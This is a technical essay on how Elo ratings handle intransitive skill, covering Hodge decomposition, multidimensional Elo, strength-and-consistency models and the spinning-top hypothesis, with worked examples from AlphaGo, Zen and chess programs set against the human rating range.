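# Intransitive skill and what a single rating hides when AI is compared with humans

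## What a rating measures and what it assumes

An Elo rating is a single number that represents how well someone plays a game. The physicist Arpad Elo developed the system for chess in the 1950s. The United States Chess Federation published its first national list in 1960, and the international federation, FIDE, adopted the system in 1970 (Howard, 2026, *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*). People have since adapted it for Go, Scrabble, tennis and football, and for testing computer programs.

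People also usually rely on ratings when they say that a program has passed the best humans. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5185 in 2017, which the blog post *truth from zero* (2017) put more than 1,500 points above the strongest people. But that rating came from games among versions of AlphaGo, and only a few earlier matches against two professionals tied those games to the human scale, so what the 1,500-point gap measures is open to question.

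### From results to a number

A game gives each player a score S: 1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss. If player A has the rating a and player B has the rating b, the Elo formula predicts A's average score against B:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A 200-point lead gives about 0.76, and a 400-point lead gives about 0.91, or odds of 10 to 1. A 1,500-point lead gives odds of about 5,600 to 1, a forecast that would take many thousands of games to check. FIDE's rating regulations (2023) list 0.92 for 400 points because their table follows the normal curve that Elo started from, while most software now uses the logistic curve above. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) explains how the two curves relate.

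After each game the rating moves by a fraction of the surprise:

new a = a + K(S − E)

K sets how much a game can change a player's rating. FIDE uses a K of 40 for newcomers, 20 for most players below 2400 and 10 for those who have reached 2400. If a player rated 1800 with a K of 20 meets one rated 2000, the lower-rated player's expected score is 0.24, so they gain 15.2 points for a win, gain 5.2 for a draw and lose 4.8 for a loss. By the same formula, beating a far weaker opponent should earn almost nothing, but FIDE used to count any gap above 400 points as 400. With a K of 10, each such win therefore earned 10 × (1 − 0.92) = 0.8 points. ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, gained nine points under this rule by winning eleven games in weak tournaments. FIDE has since dropped the cap for players rated 2650 or more.

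*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that Elo ratings stop changing exactly when each player's total predicted score equals that player's total actual score. Only these totals have to match, so many different tables of who beats whom lead to the same ratings. Most of Elo's potential problems come from this.

Step-by-step updating suits people, who play a few dozen games and change over the years, but it suits programs badly. Wise (2021), in *Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games*, considers a program that wins 65 percent of 400 games against an opponent rated 1250. That record justifies a rating near 1357, but the classic formula, applied to all 400 games at once with a large K, gives 8210. Testers often fit all the ratings jointly instead. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which compares AI models by playing their creations against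 one another, chooses the ratings that best fit the whole table of results and sets their average at 1000.

### Only differences count

The average of 1000 is a convention. The formula uses only the difference between the players' ratings, b − a, so adding 500 points to everybody's rating changes no prediction. A player rated 2400 has the same expected score against one rated 2200 as an 1800 has against a 1600. The size of a point is also a convention, and FIDE's regulations call the scale "an arbitrary one". A rating gives a player's position within a pool, the set of opponents whose results determine it, and not an absolute amount of skill.

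Because ratings measure players relative to one another, they can miss an improvement that everyone shares. In September 2020 Stockfish, a free chess program already stronger than any human, acquired a neural network and improved sharply, and anyone could study with it. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, examined 3.9 million tournament games from 2015 to 2023. The share of draws rose from about 24 to about 28 percent. Stronger players draw more often, so this looks like a general improvement. Judged by draws, a player rated 2000 after the change resembled one rated 2144 before it. Yet the median rating fell from 1951 to 1928. Ben-Moshe and Genesove could not observe who trained with the new program, so its role is an inference, but the mismatch between draws and ratings exists whatever the cause.

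### Transitive, additive, cyclic

Placing everyone on one line also requires an assumption about who beats whom. The weaker assumption is that results are transitive, meaning that if A usually (more than half the time) beats B, and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Transitivity only puts the players in order.

Elo requires more than a consistent order of players. It also predicts margins, so results must be additive. The log-odds of a winning probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and results are additive when, for every three players A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) describes the same property as odds that multiply along a chain. For example, a 200-point lead makes a player a 3.2-to-1 favourite, so if A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, then A leads C by 400 and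 must be a 10-to-1 favourite over C.

People rely on this stronger assumption when they compare programs with humans. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked Go player, in May 2017, and a version from that October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* argues that if the May version would have won more than 11 percent of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would win more than half. The threshold is 11 percent because the October version's odds against the May version, roughly 8 to 1, and the May version's odds against Ke Jie, roughly 1 to 8, then multiply to even odds. Transitivity alone would not justify this inference, because if Ke Jie and the October version both usually beat the May version, either could usually beat the other.

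*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) describes grades between the two assumptions. When A is the favourite over B and B is the favourite over C, *moderate* transitivity requires A's chance of beating C to be at least the smaller of A's chance against B and B's chance against C. *Strong* transitivity requires it to be at least the larger.

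The grades matter because a game can be perfectly transitive and still defeat Elo. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, construct a family of such cases, in which the best player beats everyone narrowly and the second-best crushes the third. With numbers filled in, and every pair playing equally often, one case looks like this:

| Pairing | True winning chance of the first-named | Chance according to fitted Elo ratings |
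|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| A against C | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| B against C | 0.95 | 0.79 |

A is better than both B and C, but B takes so many points from C that B's total is higher, and the fitted ratings put B about 77 points above A. This table contains no cycle, in which each player is better than the next and the last is better than the first. The case is moderately transitive but not strongly transitive. Under strong transitivity and an even schedule, Elo would get the order right, though the margins could still be wrong.

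In some games, players cannot be ranked by who usually beats whom. A cycle is a ring of players each of whom usually beats the next, and a relation that contains one is intransitive. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) describes a cycle of three players as the simplest obstruction to a ranking. Treat rock, paper and scissors as three players, each of whom always makes the same throw. Each wins every game against one rival and loses every game against the other, so each scores half its points. Equal ratings reproduce those totals, so Elo gives all three players the same number and predicts 50 percent for every pairing, although the true figure is always 0 or 100.

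Balduzzi and colleagues show that Elo ratings can be right exactly when, for every three players A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A sum to zero. In a softer rock-paper-scissors where each player beats the next 90 percent of the time, each of the three log-odds is about 2.2, so they sum to about 6.6 instead of zero. The cyclic component is the part of the log-odds that the best additive ratings leave unexplained. Real players may not meet this condition. *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (2026) points out that Elo's formula is an assumption about probabilities, which observed results can contradict.

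### Strategies, best responses and equilibrium

Game theory shows that a game has a best way of playing even if player A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, at least when the game is finite and has two players with opposed interests.

A strategy is a complete rule for what to do in every position that could arise. A program at fixed settings counts as one strategy. List the strategies down the side and along the top of a table, write in each cell the row's expected score against the column, and the result is a payoff matrix. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, the game is zero-sum. (With scores between 0 and 1 the two entries for a pairing add up to 1, but subtracting a half from each makes the name literally true.)

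A best response to an opponent is the strategy that scores highest against that opponent, as paper does against rock. It may still lose badly to the other players.

A player using a randomised strategy chooses among strategies with fixed probabilities, such as a third each for rock, paper and scissors. A Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game is a pair of strategies, randomised or not, that are best responses to each other, meaning neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

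### Why an unbeatable strategy exists

For chess and Go, the argument is backward induction, usually credited to Ernst Zermelo in 1913. Both players see the whole board, chance plays no part, and suitable rules against repetition make every game end. Each finished position is labelled a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Each earlier position then gets the best label that the player to move can reach in one move. Repeating this step eventually labels the opening position, and that label is the value of the game. A player who always makes a move that keeps the current label can never do worse than that value against any opponent. If perfect chess is a draw, such a player never loses. If one colour has a forced win, the player scores at least even over two games with colours swapped.

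Nobody can carry out this labelling for full chess or Go, because the trees are far too large. Chess programs approximate it. Stockfish's developers explain that a plain search of every reply would reach a depth of only eight or perhaps ten half-moves, even at millions of positions a second. Their program therefore discards most branches without examining them and uses estimates in place of true labels, so it can misjudge a position or miss a winning move.

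Rock-paper-scissors needs a different argument, since the players move at the same time and any fixed throw has a best response that beats it. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers this case and every other finite two-player zero-sum game. Write u(x, y) for the expected score of a randomised strategy x against a randomised strategy y. The theorem states that

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y).

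The left side is the highest score one player can guarantee even if the opponent knows x and responds as well as possible. The right side is the lowest score to which the opponent can hold that player. Because the two are equal, there is a value here too, and a strategy that secures it. In rock-paper-scissors the value is one half, and a player secures it by throwing each hand with probability one third. This strategy is unbeatable only on average, and it is not dominant, since it scores one half against an opponent who always throws rock, while paper scores 1. John Nash later proved that equilibria exist in finite games with any number of players, but outside two-player zero-sum games an equilibrium strategy does not come with the same guarantee.

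### Why imperfect players can still form cycles

The guarantee applies only when one side plays the unbeatable strategy, so it doesn't constrain how two flawed players fare against each other.

Suppose that chess is a draw with correct play, and that three programs play correctly except for one weakness each. Program A opens with the c-pawn and loses as Black whenever White opens with the b-pawn. B opens with the f-pawn and loses to the c-pawn. C opens with the b-pawn and loses to the f-pawn. A beats B when it has White and draws when it has Black, so it averages 0.75 points per game. B likewise averages 0.75 against C, and C averages 0.75 against A. The three programs form a cycle even though the game has an unbeatable strategy. If a flawless fourth program that always opens with the e-pawn joins them, it draws every game, and all four programs end up with the same rating. Only the fourth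 has zero exploitability, which is the margin by which a best response to a program can beat the value of the game.

Real programs have weaknesses of this sort. In a mailing-list discussion that Yamashita (2021) opened under the title *CGOS source on github*, David Wu, the developer of the Go program KataGo, described an intricate corner sequence known as the flying dagger. He estimated that certain pairings of programs might enter it in as many as 30 percent of their games. In those pairings, the two programs' preferences happen to combine so that one of them plays into a position it misjudges and starts the game behind. Another pairing may avoid that position altogether. Wu's figures are a practitioner's impression rather than a count, but the mechanism is the same as in the chess example. Overall strength alone does not determine the result, because it also depends on whether the two programs'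 habits lead to a position that one of them misjudges.

### The human range on a rating scale

The human range in chess normally runs from a beginner's rating to the highest that any person has held. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) sets the ends at 800 and 2882, Magnus Carlsen's peak of May 2014, which Howard still gives as the record in August 2026. Our World in Data's *Chess ability of the best computers* plots the best programs against lines at both values, with an intermediate player at 1700 and an expert at 2300. On AI Impacts' dating, machines entered the range by 1957 and left it in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 stood at 2902 on a Swedish list of computer ratings. This comparison assumes that the computer and human lists share a zero and a unit. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the Swedish list's ratings were lowered by 100 points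 in 2000 because the top looked too high next to humans. Stockfish's developers now consider it almost impossible to place their program on the human scale, since a human would first have to take at least a handful of draws and wins from it. The comparison also assumes that results are close enough to additive for a gap of 300 points to mean the same whichever opponents produced it. Reading "above the range" as "beats everyone in it" further assumes that there are no cycles in the combined pool of programs and people, and the main objections to the idea of a human range begin with this assumption.

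## Separating the cyclic part of skill from the ranked part

Given enough results, it is possible to calculate how far a group of players departs from a single ranking. Balduzzi and colleagues do this with the Hodge decomposition, a technique from geometry that splits a payoff matrix into a part that ratings can represent and a cyclic part that they cannot.

### The Hodge decomposition

For every pair of players i and j, write L(i, j) for the log-odds of i beating j, using natural logarithms. These are positive when i is the favourite, negative when j is, and zero for an even pairing. A player's rating is the average of their log-odds against all n players, counting the pairing with themselves as zero:

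r(i) = (L(i, 1) + L(i, 2) + … + L(i, n)) / n

The cyclic component is whatever the rating differences leave over:

c(i, j) = L(i, j) − (r(i) − r(j))

One unit on this scale is about 174 Elo points. The leftovers in each player's row add up to zero, so a player who does better than the ratings predict against some opponents does worse against others by the same total. These ratings make the sum of the squared leftovers as small as possible.

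The remainder c(i, j) is called cyclic because it can also be calculated by adding the log-odds round a cycle of three players. For a third player k, the sum is L(i, j) + L(j, k) + L(k, i), and its average over every possible k is exactly c(i, j). The condition for Elo to be exactly right is that the log-odds sum to zero round every three players, because every cyclic term is then zero and L(i, j) = r(i) − r(j).

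The cyclic part of skill has many more free parameters than the ranked part. Eight players have 28 pairings, and describing the log-odds for all of them takes 7 independent numbers for the ratings and 21 for the cyclic terms. A table of random log-odds would therefore be about three-quarters cyclic, so when ratings fit a real table well, that is evidence that skill in the game is mostly ranked.

The calculation needs a figure for every pair of players. Hisaya Okahara and colleagues point out in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* that if two players have never met, any figure for them is an extrapolation from a model.

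### Two versions of AlphaGo and Zen

Balduzzi and colleagues apply the method to a table from DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo, in which versions of the program played one another and Zen, a commercial Go program. One version had a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another had a policy network, which proposes moves. These two versions and Zen form a cycle. The value-net version beat the policy-net version in 70 percent of their games, the policy-net version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value-net version in 60 percent of their games.

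A winning probability of 1.0 has infinite log-odds, so the calculation needs a slightly smaller number. With 0.99 in its place, the ratings come out at about 0.15 for the value-net version, 1.25 for the policy-net version and −1.40 for Zen:

| Pairing | Winning chance of the first-named | Log-odds | Rating difference | Cyclic term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-net against policy-net | 0.70 | 0.85 | −1.10 | 1.95 |
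| Policy-net against Zen | 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.65 | 1.95 |
| Zen against value-net | 0.60 | 0.41 | −1.54 | 1.95 |

The cyclic term is the same for each pairing because three players form only one triple. At 1.95, or about 340 Elo points, it is larger than two of the three rating differences, but its size depends heavily on the choice of 0.99. It would be 1.15 with 0.9 and 2.72 with 0.999. The table shows that the three programs form a cycle, which would be true for any choice above 0.5, but it does not establish how large the cyclic component is.

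Elo's updates converge to slightly different ratings because they match total scores instead of averaging log-odds. Fitted to these three programs alone, Elo gives about 0.14, 0.41 and −0.55. Changing the 0.99 back to 1.0 hardly affects these ratings, because it raises the score by only 0.01, whereas the log-odds would become infinite. Both methods rank the policy-net version first and Zen last, which makes the wrong program the favourite in two of the three pairings.

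### Multidimensional Elo

Giving each player several skill scores can describe a cycle only if the formula lets one player's scores interact with the other's. Suppose every Go program had separate scores for openings, fighting and endgames, and the program with the higher weighted sum was the favourite. A weighted sum is a single number, so each program would still have a single rating, as in Elo.

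Multidimensional Elo, or mElo, does this. Balduzzi and colleagues keep the rating r and add a pair of coordinates, x and y, for each player. The predicted log-odds of i beating j are

r(i) − r(j) + x(i)y(j) − y(i)x(j)

The added part changes sign when i and j swap places, because one player's advantage is the other's disadvantage. If each player is plotted as a point (x, y), the added part is the product of the two players' distances from the origin and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from i to j. Each player therefore has an extra advantage over players less than half a turn anticlockwise from them and an extra disadvantage against those less than half a turn clockwise. A player at the origin has neither, so plain ratings suffice for that player's games.

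The three Go programs fit this picture exactly if each is placed 1.5 units from the origin, a third of a turn apart, in the order value-net, policy-net, Zen. The added part is then 1.5 × 1.5 × sin 120°, or 1.95, for each program against the next. For the value-net version against the policy-net version, the total is 0.15 − 1.25 + 1.95 = 0.85, a 70 percent chance of winning. Larger pools may contain several unrelated cycles, and mElo can then use more pairs of coordinates, each adding a term of the same form.

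Balduzzi and colleagues compared Elo with the one-pair version of mElo on the whole table of eight programs, seven versions of AlphaGo and Zen. Their measure of error is the square root of the summed squared differences between predicted and actual probabilities. Elo's error was 0.85 and mElo's was 0.35. Spread over the 56 entries that compare different programs, those are typical errors of about 11 and 5 percentage points. For the three programs in the cycle, the predictions were:

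| Pairing | Actual | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-net beats policy-net | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Policy-net beats Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Zen beats value-net | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

mElo was certain to fit somewhat better than Elo because it has three adjustable numbers per program instead of one, and the comparison measures fit to a known table, not success at forecasting new games. mElo also gets all three favourites right, which is better evidence because no set of single ratings could do so.

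### A cyclic component without a cycle

A table can have a large "cyclic component" even if it contains no players who beat one another in a ring, despite the name.

Suppose A beats B 60 percent of the time, B beats C 60 percent, and A beats C 99 percent. The ranking is clearly A, B, C. If ratings were additive, the first two results would imply that A beats C only 69 percent of the time, so the results are not additive. The row averages are 1.67, 0 and −1.67, and each pairing has a cyclic term of 1.26 (about 220 Elo points). That term arises only because A's margin over C is larger than the other two margins imply.

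For three players, the cyclic term matters if it is large enough to reverse a result the ratings predict. The table below compares it with the gaps between neighbouring ratings in this example, in the previous section's case where A beats both B and C 55 percent of the time and B beats C 95 percent of the time, and among the Go programs.

| Results | Order by rating | Gaps between neighbours | Cyclic term | Who actually beats whom |
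|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 60 and 99 percent | A, B, C | 1.67 and 1.67 | 1.26 | A, B, C in order |
| 55, 55 and 95 percent | B, A, C | 0.78 and 1.18 | 0.98 | A, B, C in order |
| Go programs | Policy-net, value-net, Zen | 1.10 and 1.54 | 1.95 | A cycle |

In each of these cases the cyclic term favours the lower-rated of two neighbours. When it is smaller than both gaps, the ratings get every favourite right. When it exceeds one gap, the ratings put two players in the wrong order, though a correct order exists. Only when it exceeds both is there a cycle. (If the term works in the other direction, favouring the higher-rated neighbour, it makes a cycle only by exceeding the whole gap between the top player and the bottom one.)

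Okahara and colleagues give an equivalent test that does not use the ratings. When A is the favourite over B and B over C, the test adds the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The three players form a cycle if this sum is greater than the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. The triple is strongly transitive if the sum is no greater than the smaller of those two log-odds. In the example with 60, 60 and 99 percent, the sum is negative, so the triple meets this standard, the strictest short of additivity, even though it has a sizeable cyclic component.

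Reducing the cyclic component to one summary figure can mislead. *Ranking football teams via the higher-order decomposition of performance networks* (2026) divides the sum of squares of the cyclic part by that of the whole, which gives an index from 0 to 1, and reports that ratings recover a league's order less well as cyclic results emerge. The index is about 0.52 for the three Go programs, which have no consistent order, and 0.22 for the example with 60, 60 and 99 percent. But if A beats B 90 percent of the time, B beats C 90 percent, and A beats C only 51 percent, the index is 0.65, higher than for the Go programs, even though these players have a consistent order.

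Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, propose a related measure, the size of the cyclic part divided by the size of the ranked part, after adding 1 to each. They call a game "effectively intransitive" when this ratio is above 1. The measure passes their own tests. Three simulated players who throw only rock or scissors, with different frequencies, never score above 1, while three who lean towards rock, paper and scissors respectively always do. The Go programs score 1.03. The players with results of 90, 90 and 51 percent score 1.27, although there is no cycle among them. Measures of this kind show how badly a single rating describes the margins, but to find out whether a ranking exists, one has to look at who beats whom.

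### Strength and consistency

Bertrand and colleagues argue that many real games are transitive but non-additive, and that a rating system should at least rank the players in those games correctly.

Elo's error in the case with 55, 55 and 95 percent can be generalized by letting A beat each of the others with probability g and B beat C with probability d, both above one half. On an even schedule, A's total score is 2g and B's is (1 − g) + d, so Elo rates B above A whenever d is greater than 3g − 1. If A wins 55 percent of the time, this happens when B beats C more than 65 percent of the time. It cannot happen if A wins at least two-thirds of the time. mElo has the same problem because it starts by averaging each row, which leaves A rated below B even though its coordinates then correct the prediction for A against B.

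Their remedy is to drop the initial averaging and give each player two scores, a strength s and a consistency v. For a transitive game, v is positive for everyone and the log-odds of i beating j are

v(i) × v(j) × (s(i) − s(j))

Only the strengths decide who is the favourite, so ranking players by strength gives the right order. The consistencies increase or decrease the favourite's advantage. A highly consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and reliably loses to stronger ones, while an inconsistent player has close games with everybody. When every consistency is 1, the formula reduces to Elo.

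One set of scores that exactly fits the example with 55, 55 and 95 percent gives A, B and C strengths of 2.01, 1.19 and 0, and consistencies of 0.1, 2.47 and 1. A's wins are so narrow because A, though the strongest player, is very inconsistent.

The two scores can also reveal a cycle. As with mElo, each player can be plotted as a point, here at (s × v, v). Bertrand and colleagues prove that the players have a consistent order if the origin lies outside the shape enclosing all the points, and form a cycle if it lies inside. When the origin is outside, some line through it has every player on one side, and a ray rotating about the origin from one end of that line to the other passes the players in order of strength. When the origin is inside, the players surround it, so the ray comes back to where it started.

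Larger tables generally need more than one such pair of scores, added together, but at most one of the pairs can be transitive. Any transitive pair can be written so that all its v scores are positive. If there were two transitive pairs, multiplying their v scores player by player and adding the products would give a positive number. But that sum must be zero, because the procedure that produces the pairs makes them perpendicular. Bertrand and colleagues call a game transitive if its largest pair is transitive. This is a convention, since the smaller pairs can still reverse who is favored in some close pairings.

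To test their system, Bertrand and colleagues took payoff matrices from programs playing a range of games, hid a fifth of the entries and predicted them from the rest. Averaged over all the games, the system predicted the hidden entries better than mElo did, while using fewer numbers per player. It improved on Elo most in games with strong cycles, such as Blotto, in which players divide troops among battlefields, and Kuhn poker, which uses three cards. Extra scores did not help in Connect Four or a small version of the board game Quoridor, and the researchers could not explain why.

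One pair of scores, strength and consistency, is not enough to describe a game that is both ranked and cyclic. Such a game needs at least one pair for each part. In an artificial test on a table that mixed a perfectly additive game and a perfectly cyclic one in equal parts, the mean squared error was 0.036 with Elo, 0.034 with one pair and 0.0025 with two.

Bertrand and colleagues also tested the system on human results. It measured chess as fully transitive among strong players on the site Lichess once they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times. StarCraft II, a strategy video game, measured as less transitive than chess even with a threshold of 200 meetings. Such thresholds reduce noise, but they also restrict the sample to people who play each other often. The system predicted StarCraft results better than Elo only after the researchers added a penalty to stop it fitting noise,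 and the improvement was smaller than on the programs' matrices.

Vadori and Savani (2024) prove in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* that Elo keeps the order of any transitive game if the probabilities are first suitably transformed. For instance, a steep curve might turn 0.55 into 0.90 and 0.95 into 0.91. In the example with 55, 55 and 95 percent, A would then total 1.80 points against 1.01 for B, and Elo would rank them correctly. Their method trains a neural network to split a game into ranked and cyclic parts, prioritizing who beats whom over the exact margins.

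### How Elo behaves when results are not additive

People will keep using Elo for games that violate its assumptions, so it matters what the ratings converge to in those games. Hamilton and colleagues prove one reassuring result and one troubling one.

The reassuring result is that Elo still has a destination. If the winning probabilities stay fixed and the schedule connects all the players, directly or through others, there is exactly one set of ratings at which nobody's rating is expected to change. When ratings are very far from it, expected results pull them back, and a fixed-point theorem then guarantees that a balance exists. (Real ratings hover around this point and never come to rest, because each game still moves them.)

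Unless the log-odds are additive, the ratings Elo converges to depend on who plays whom, however many games are played. The proof uses the sparsest schedules that still connect everyone, in which only one chain of pairings links any two players. The pairings on such a schedule cannot require conflicting rating differences, so Elo matches the log-odds of every pairing that takes place. The ratings of two players who never meet then differ by the sum of the log-odds along the chain between them. If the log-odds are not additive, different chains give different sums.

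The three Go programs make a vivid case. Leave out one pairing at a time, again with 0.99 for the policy-net version against Zen, and Elo converges to these orders:

| Pairings that take place | Final order | Elo points between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Value-net–policy-net, policy-net–Zen | Value-net, policy-net, Zen | 147 and 798 |
| Policy-net–Zen, Zen–value-net | Policy-net, Zen, value-net | 798 and 70 |
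| Zen–value-net, value-net–policy-net | Zen, value-net, policy-net | 70 and 147 |

An organiser could put any of the three programs on top without changing the results of any games. Schedules that include all three pairings, but in unequal numbers, give ratings in between.

Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to intransitivity, but their theorem requires only a failure of additivity, so it also covers players who can be perfectly ranked. Suppose A beats B 60 percent of the time, B beats C 60 percent of the time, and A beats C 99 percent of the time. A finishes 141 points above C if the two are linked only through B, and 798 points above if they play each other. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) add in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that an uneven schedule can make Elo misorder even strongly transitive players. The problem applies to pools of programs and people because only a handful of matches connect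 the two groups.

### When the simpler system predicts better

If real results are not additive, a system that can represent the cyclic part should forecast them better. Tang, Wang and Jin tested this on eight sets of results: chess, Go, Renju, Scrabble, tennis, StarCraft, the card game Hearthstone, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two language models gave the better answer.

They first tested whether Elo's formula holds. They split the games in half at random, fitted ratings to one half, and added those ratings as extra inputs to an Elo-type model of the other half. If the formula were right, the extra inputs would improve the fit only by chance. The test rejected the formula in all eight collections, although for Chatbot Arena and Hearthstone it did so only after they constructed different inputs. A rejection does not prove that there are cycles, since wrong margins or changing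 skill would also lead the test to reject the formula.

They then had several systems predict each game from the games before it. One was a relative of mElo that describes each player with vectors instead of a rating. In seven of the eight collections, it lost to a system with one skill number per player. That system was sometimes Elo and sometimes Glicko or TrueSkill, which also track each rating's uncertainty. Plain Elo beat the vector system in five collections. The differences were mostly small. In chess, for example, the average penalty for wrong forecasts was 0.631 for TrueSkill and 0.639 for the vector system. Guessing 50 percent every time would score 0.693.

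Tang and colleagues explain this by dividing a rating system's error into two parts. One is the error that would remain even with the best possible settings, and the other is the error added by learning those settings from few games. Richer systems reduce the first and increase the second. The tennis players averaged about 52 matches each, too few to estimate a vector reliably. The vector system did best on the Hearthstone data, which covered only 27 types of deck with about 4,600 games each. Scarce data cannot explain every result, though. The 129 language models in Chatbot Arena averaged about 23,000 comparisons each, yet all the rating systems nearly tied, which suggests that the votes contained little cyclic structure for a richer system to use.

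Later work tries to keep the benefits of cyclic terms while avoiding their drawbacks when data are thin. *Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting* (2025) adapts Hamilton and colleagues' measure to two tennis players and the opponents they have in common. The paper treats the result only as a description, because the pairwise figures behind it come from the forecasting model itself. Okahara and colleagues' model starts by assuming that cyclic terms are near zero and lets an individual term grow only if the results strongly support it. It can also attribute part of a cycle to known features of a pairing.

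### Better predictions, but no ranking

mElo produces a forecast for every pairing. It also contains a rating for every player, and it is tempting to sort the players by that rating and read the list as a ranking corrected for cycles. But the correction is in the coordinates, and sorting by rating throws them away. In the example with 55, 55 and 95 percent, the sorted list would put B above A, who beats B. Among the Go programs it would put the policy-net version above the value-net version, which beats it 70 percent of the time. There, no other list would do better than get two of the three pairings right.

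Bertrand and colleagues' strength score ranks players only when a game is transitive. As a compromise, Okahara and colleagues' method estimates the probability that a consistent order exists, then sorts players into blocks. It ranks one block above another only when the evidence favours every member of the higher block over every member of the lower. Players who form a well-supported cycle share a block and are not ranked against each other, so the three Go programs would form one block.

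Anyone who ranks one player above another must therefore decide what "above" means. Zen is above the value-net version if "above" means winning more of the games between them, but below it if "above" means having a higher average against these three opponents. mElo can represent both facts, but it doesn't determine which one should decide the ranking.

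## The spinning-top picture of games

The size of a game's cyclic component does not show whether the cycles occur among beginners, among champions or across both groups. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) represents all the strategies of a game as a solid shape, in which height is strength and width is the number of cycles at that strength. The paper hypothesizes that this shape resembles a spinning top, with a point at the bottom, a wide middle and a narrow stem. If so, a single rating misleads most among middling players and least among the best, the level at which people usually compare programs with humans.

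The hypothesis assumes that people keep playing games that reward practice and offer a choice of styles. If practice brings progress, someone who has studied chess for a year should usually beat someone who has not, which requires a strong ranked component. Rock-paper-scissors lacks this component because there is nothing to practise. A choice of styles, such as openings that do well against some replies and badly against others, lets players of similar strength counter one another, which produces cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues expect style to matter less as players improve, because strong players leave fewer weaknesses for a particular style to exploit. The bottom of the spinning top is also narrow, because to lose even to someone who moves at random, a player has to recognise good moves and avoid them.

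In their reply to the reviewers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Czarnecki and colleagues restrict the claim to competitive, strategically deep two-player games that people made for enjoyment, rather than to strategic interaction in general. They accept that dull games may have the same shape.

### Long cycles from coded messages

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that many games contain extremely long cycles. Their proof treats moves as messages, since a player with 20 legal moves can send any number from 1 to 20 by choosing one, and an opponent who knows the code can work out the number from the move. A game is *n-bit communicative* if each player can send n bits, enough to specify one of 2^n numbers, while a win and a loss are both still possible.

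We can number 2^n strategies and choose any table of who should beat whom. Each strategy uses its first moves to spell out its own number and read its opponent's. It then looks up the pair in the table, and the two steer the game to the listed result, with the appointed loser cooperating, for instance by resigning. The strategies therefore reproduce the table exactly, even if it is one in which strategy 1 beats strategy 2, strategy 2 beats strategy 3, and so on until the last beats the first.

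This requires very little communication. In chess, White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, and none of the 400 combinations rules out a later win for either side. One move each is therefore enough to produce any table of results among 20 strategies.

Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits. Since 2^5.58 is slightly below 48, every possible 47-by-47 table has a matching set of tic-tac-toe strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits. If each player places stones only in their own half of the board and the centre stays empty, no stone can be captured, and the order in which a player fills their 180 points can carry about 1,094 bits. Either player can resign afterwards, so either can still win. Go therefore contains cycles of at least 2^1000 strategies.

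These strategies are contrived, and Czarnecki and colleagues call them "very weak". A Go player who fills half the board before starting to compete will lose to almost anyone. An opponent who learns the code can win every time by sending a number that forces the strategy to resign. The theorem shows that long cycles exist among poor strategies, but not that cycles vanish towards the top.

A referee objected in the reviews that NeurIPS published with the paper (2020) that the construction seems to work in almost any game with many moves, even one with randomly assigned results, so it cannot explain what is special about the games people enjoy. Czarnecki and colleagues replied that long cycles among weak strategies are only one property of a spinning top. They conceded that they could not prove the whole shape, which is why they call it a hypothesis.

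We can show without any hypothesis that there are no cycles at the very tip of the top. Every member of a cycle usually loses to some other member, so a strategy that nobody can beat belongs to no cycle. But this argument does not cover strategies just below the tip. The three chess programs described earlier form a cycle even though each is perfect except for one weakness in the opening.

### Layers that no cycle can cross

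Czarnecki and colleagues also define an idealised version of the shape, called a layered game. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, but within a layer any pattern of wins and losses is possible. The layers grow in size up to some level and shrink above it.

No cycle can include strategies from two different layers. If one did, moving from each strategy to the one it beats, starting in the cycle's highest layer, would lead down to a lower layer and eventually back up to the start. On the way up, a strategy in a lower layer would beat one in a higher layer, which contradicts the definition. In a layered game, the layer number is therefore a rating that always identifies the favourite when two players come from different layers.

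Layers also help explain why programs that learn by playing against themselves can go in circles. A program that trains only to beat its latest version may move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without ever leaving its layer. If the new version must instead beat every member of a complete layer, no strategy from a lower layer can succeed, and neither can a member of the same layer, because it would have to beat itself. Any strategy that succeeds must come from a higher layer, so a training population that contains a whole layer guarantees progress. If the hypothesis is right, filling a layer takes the most opponents at middling strength.

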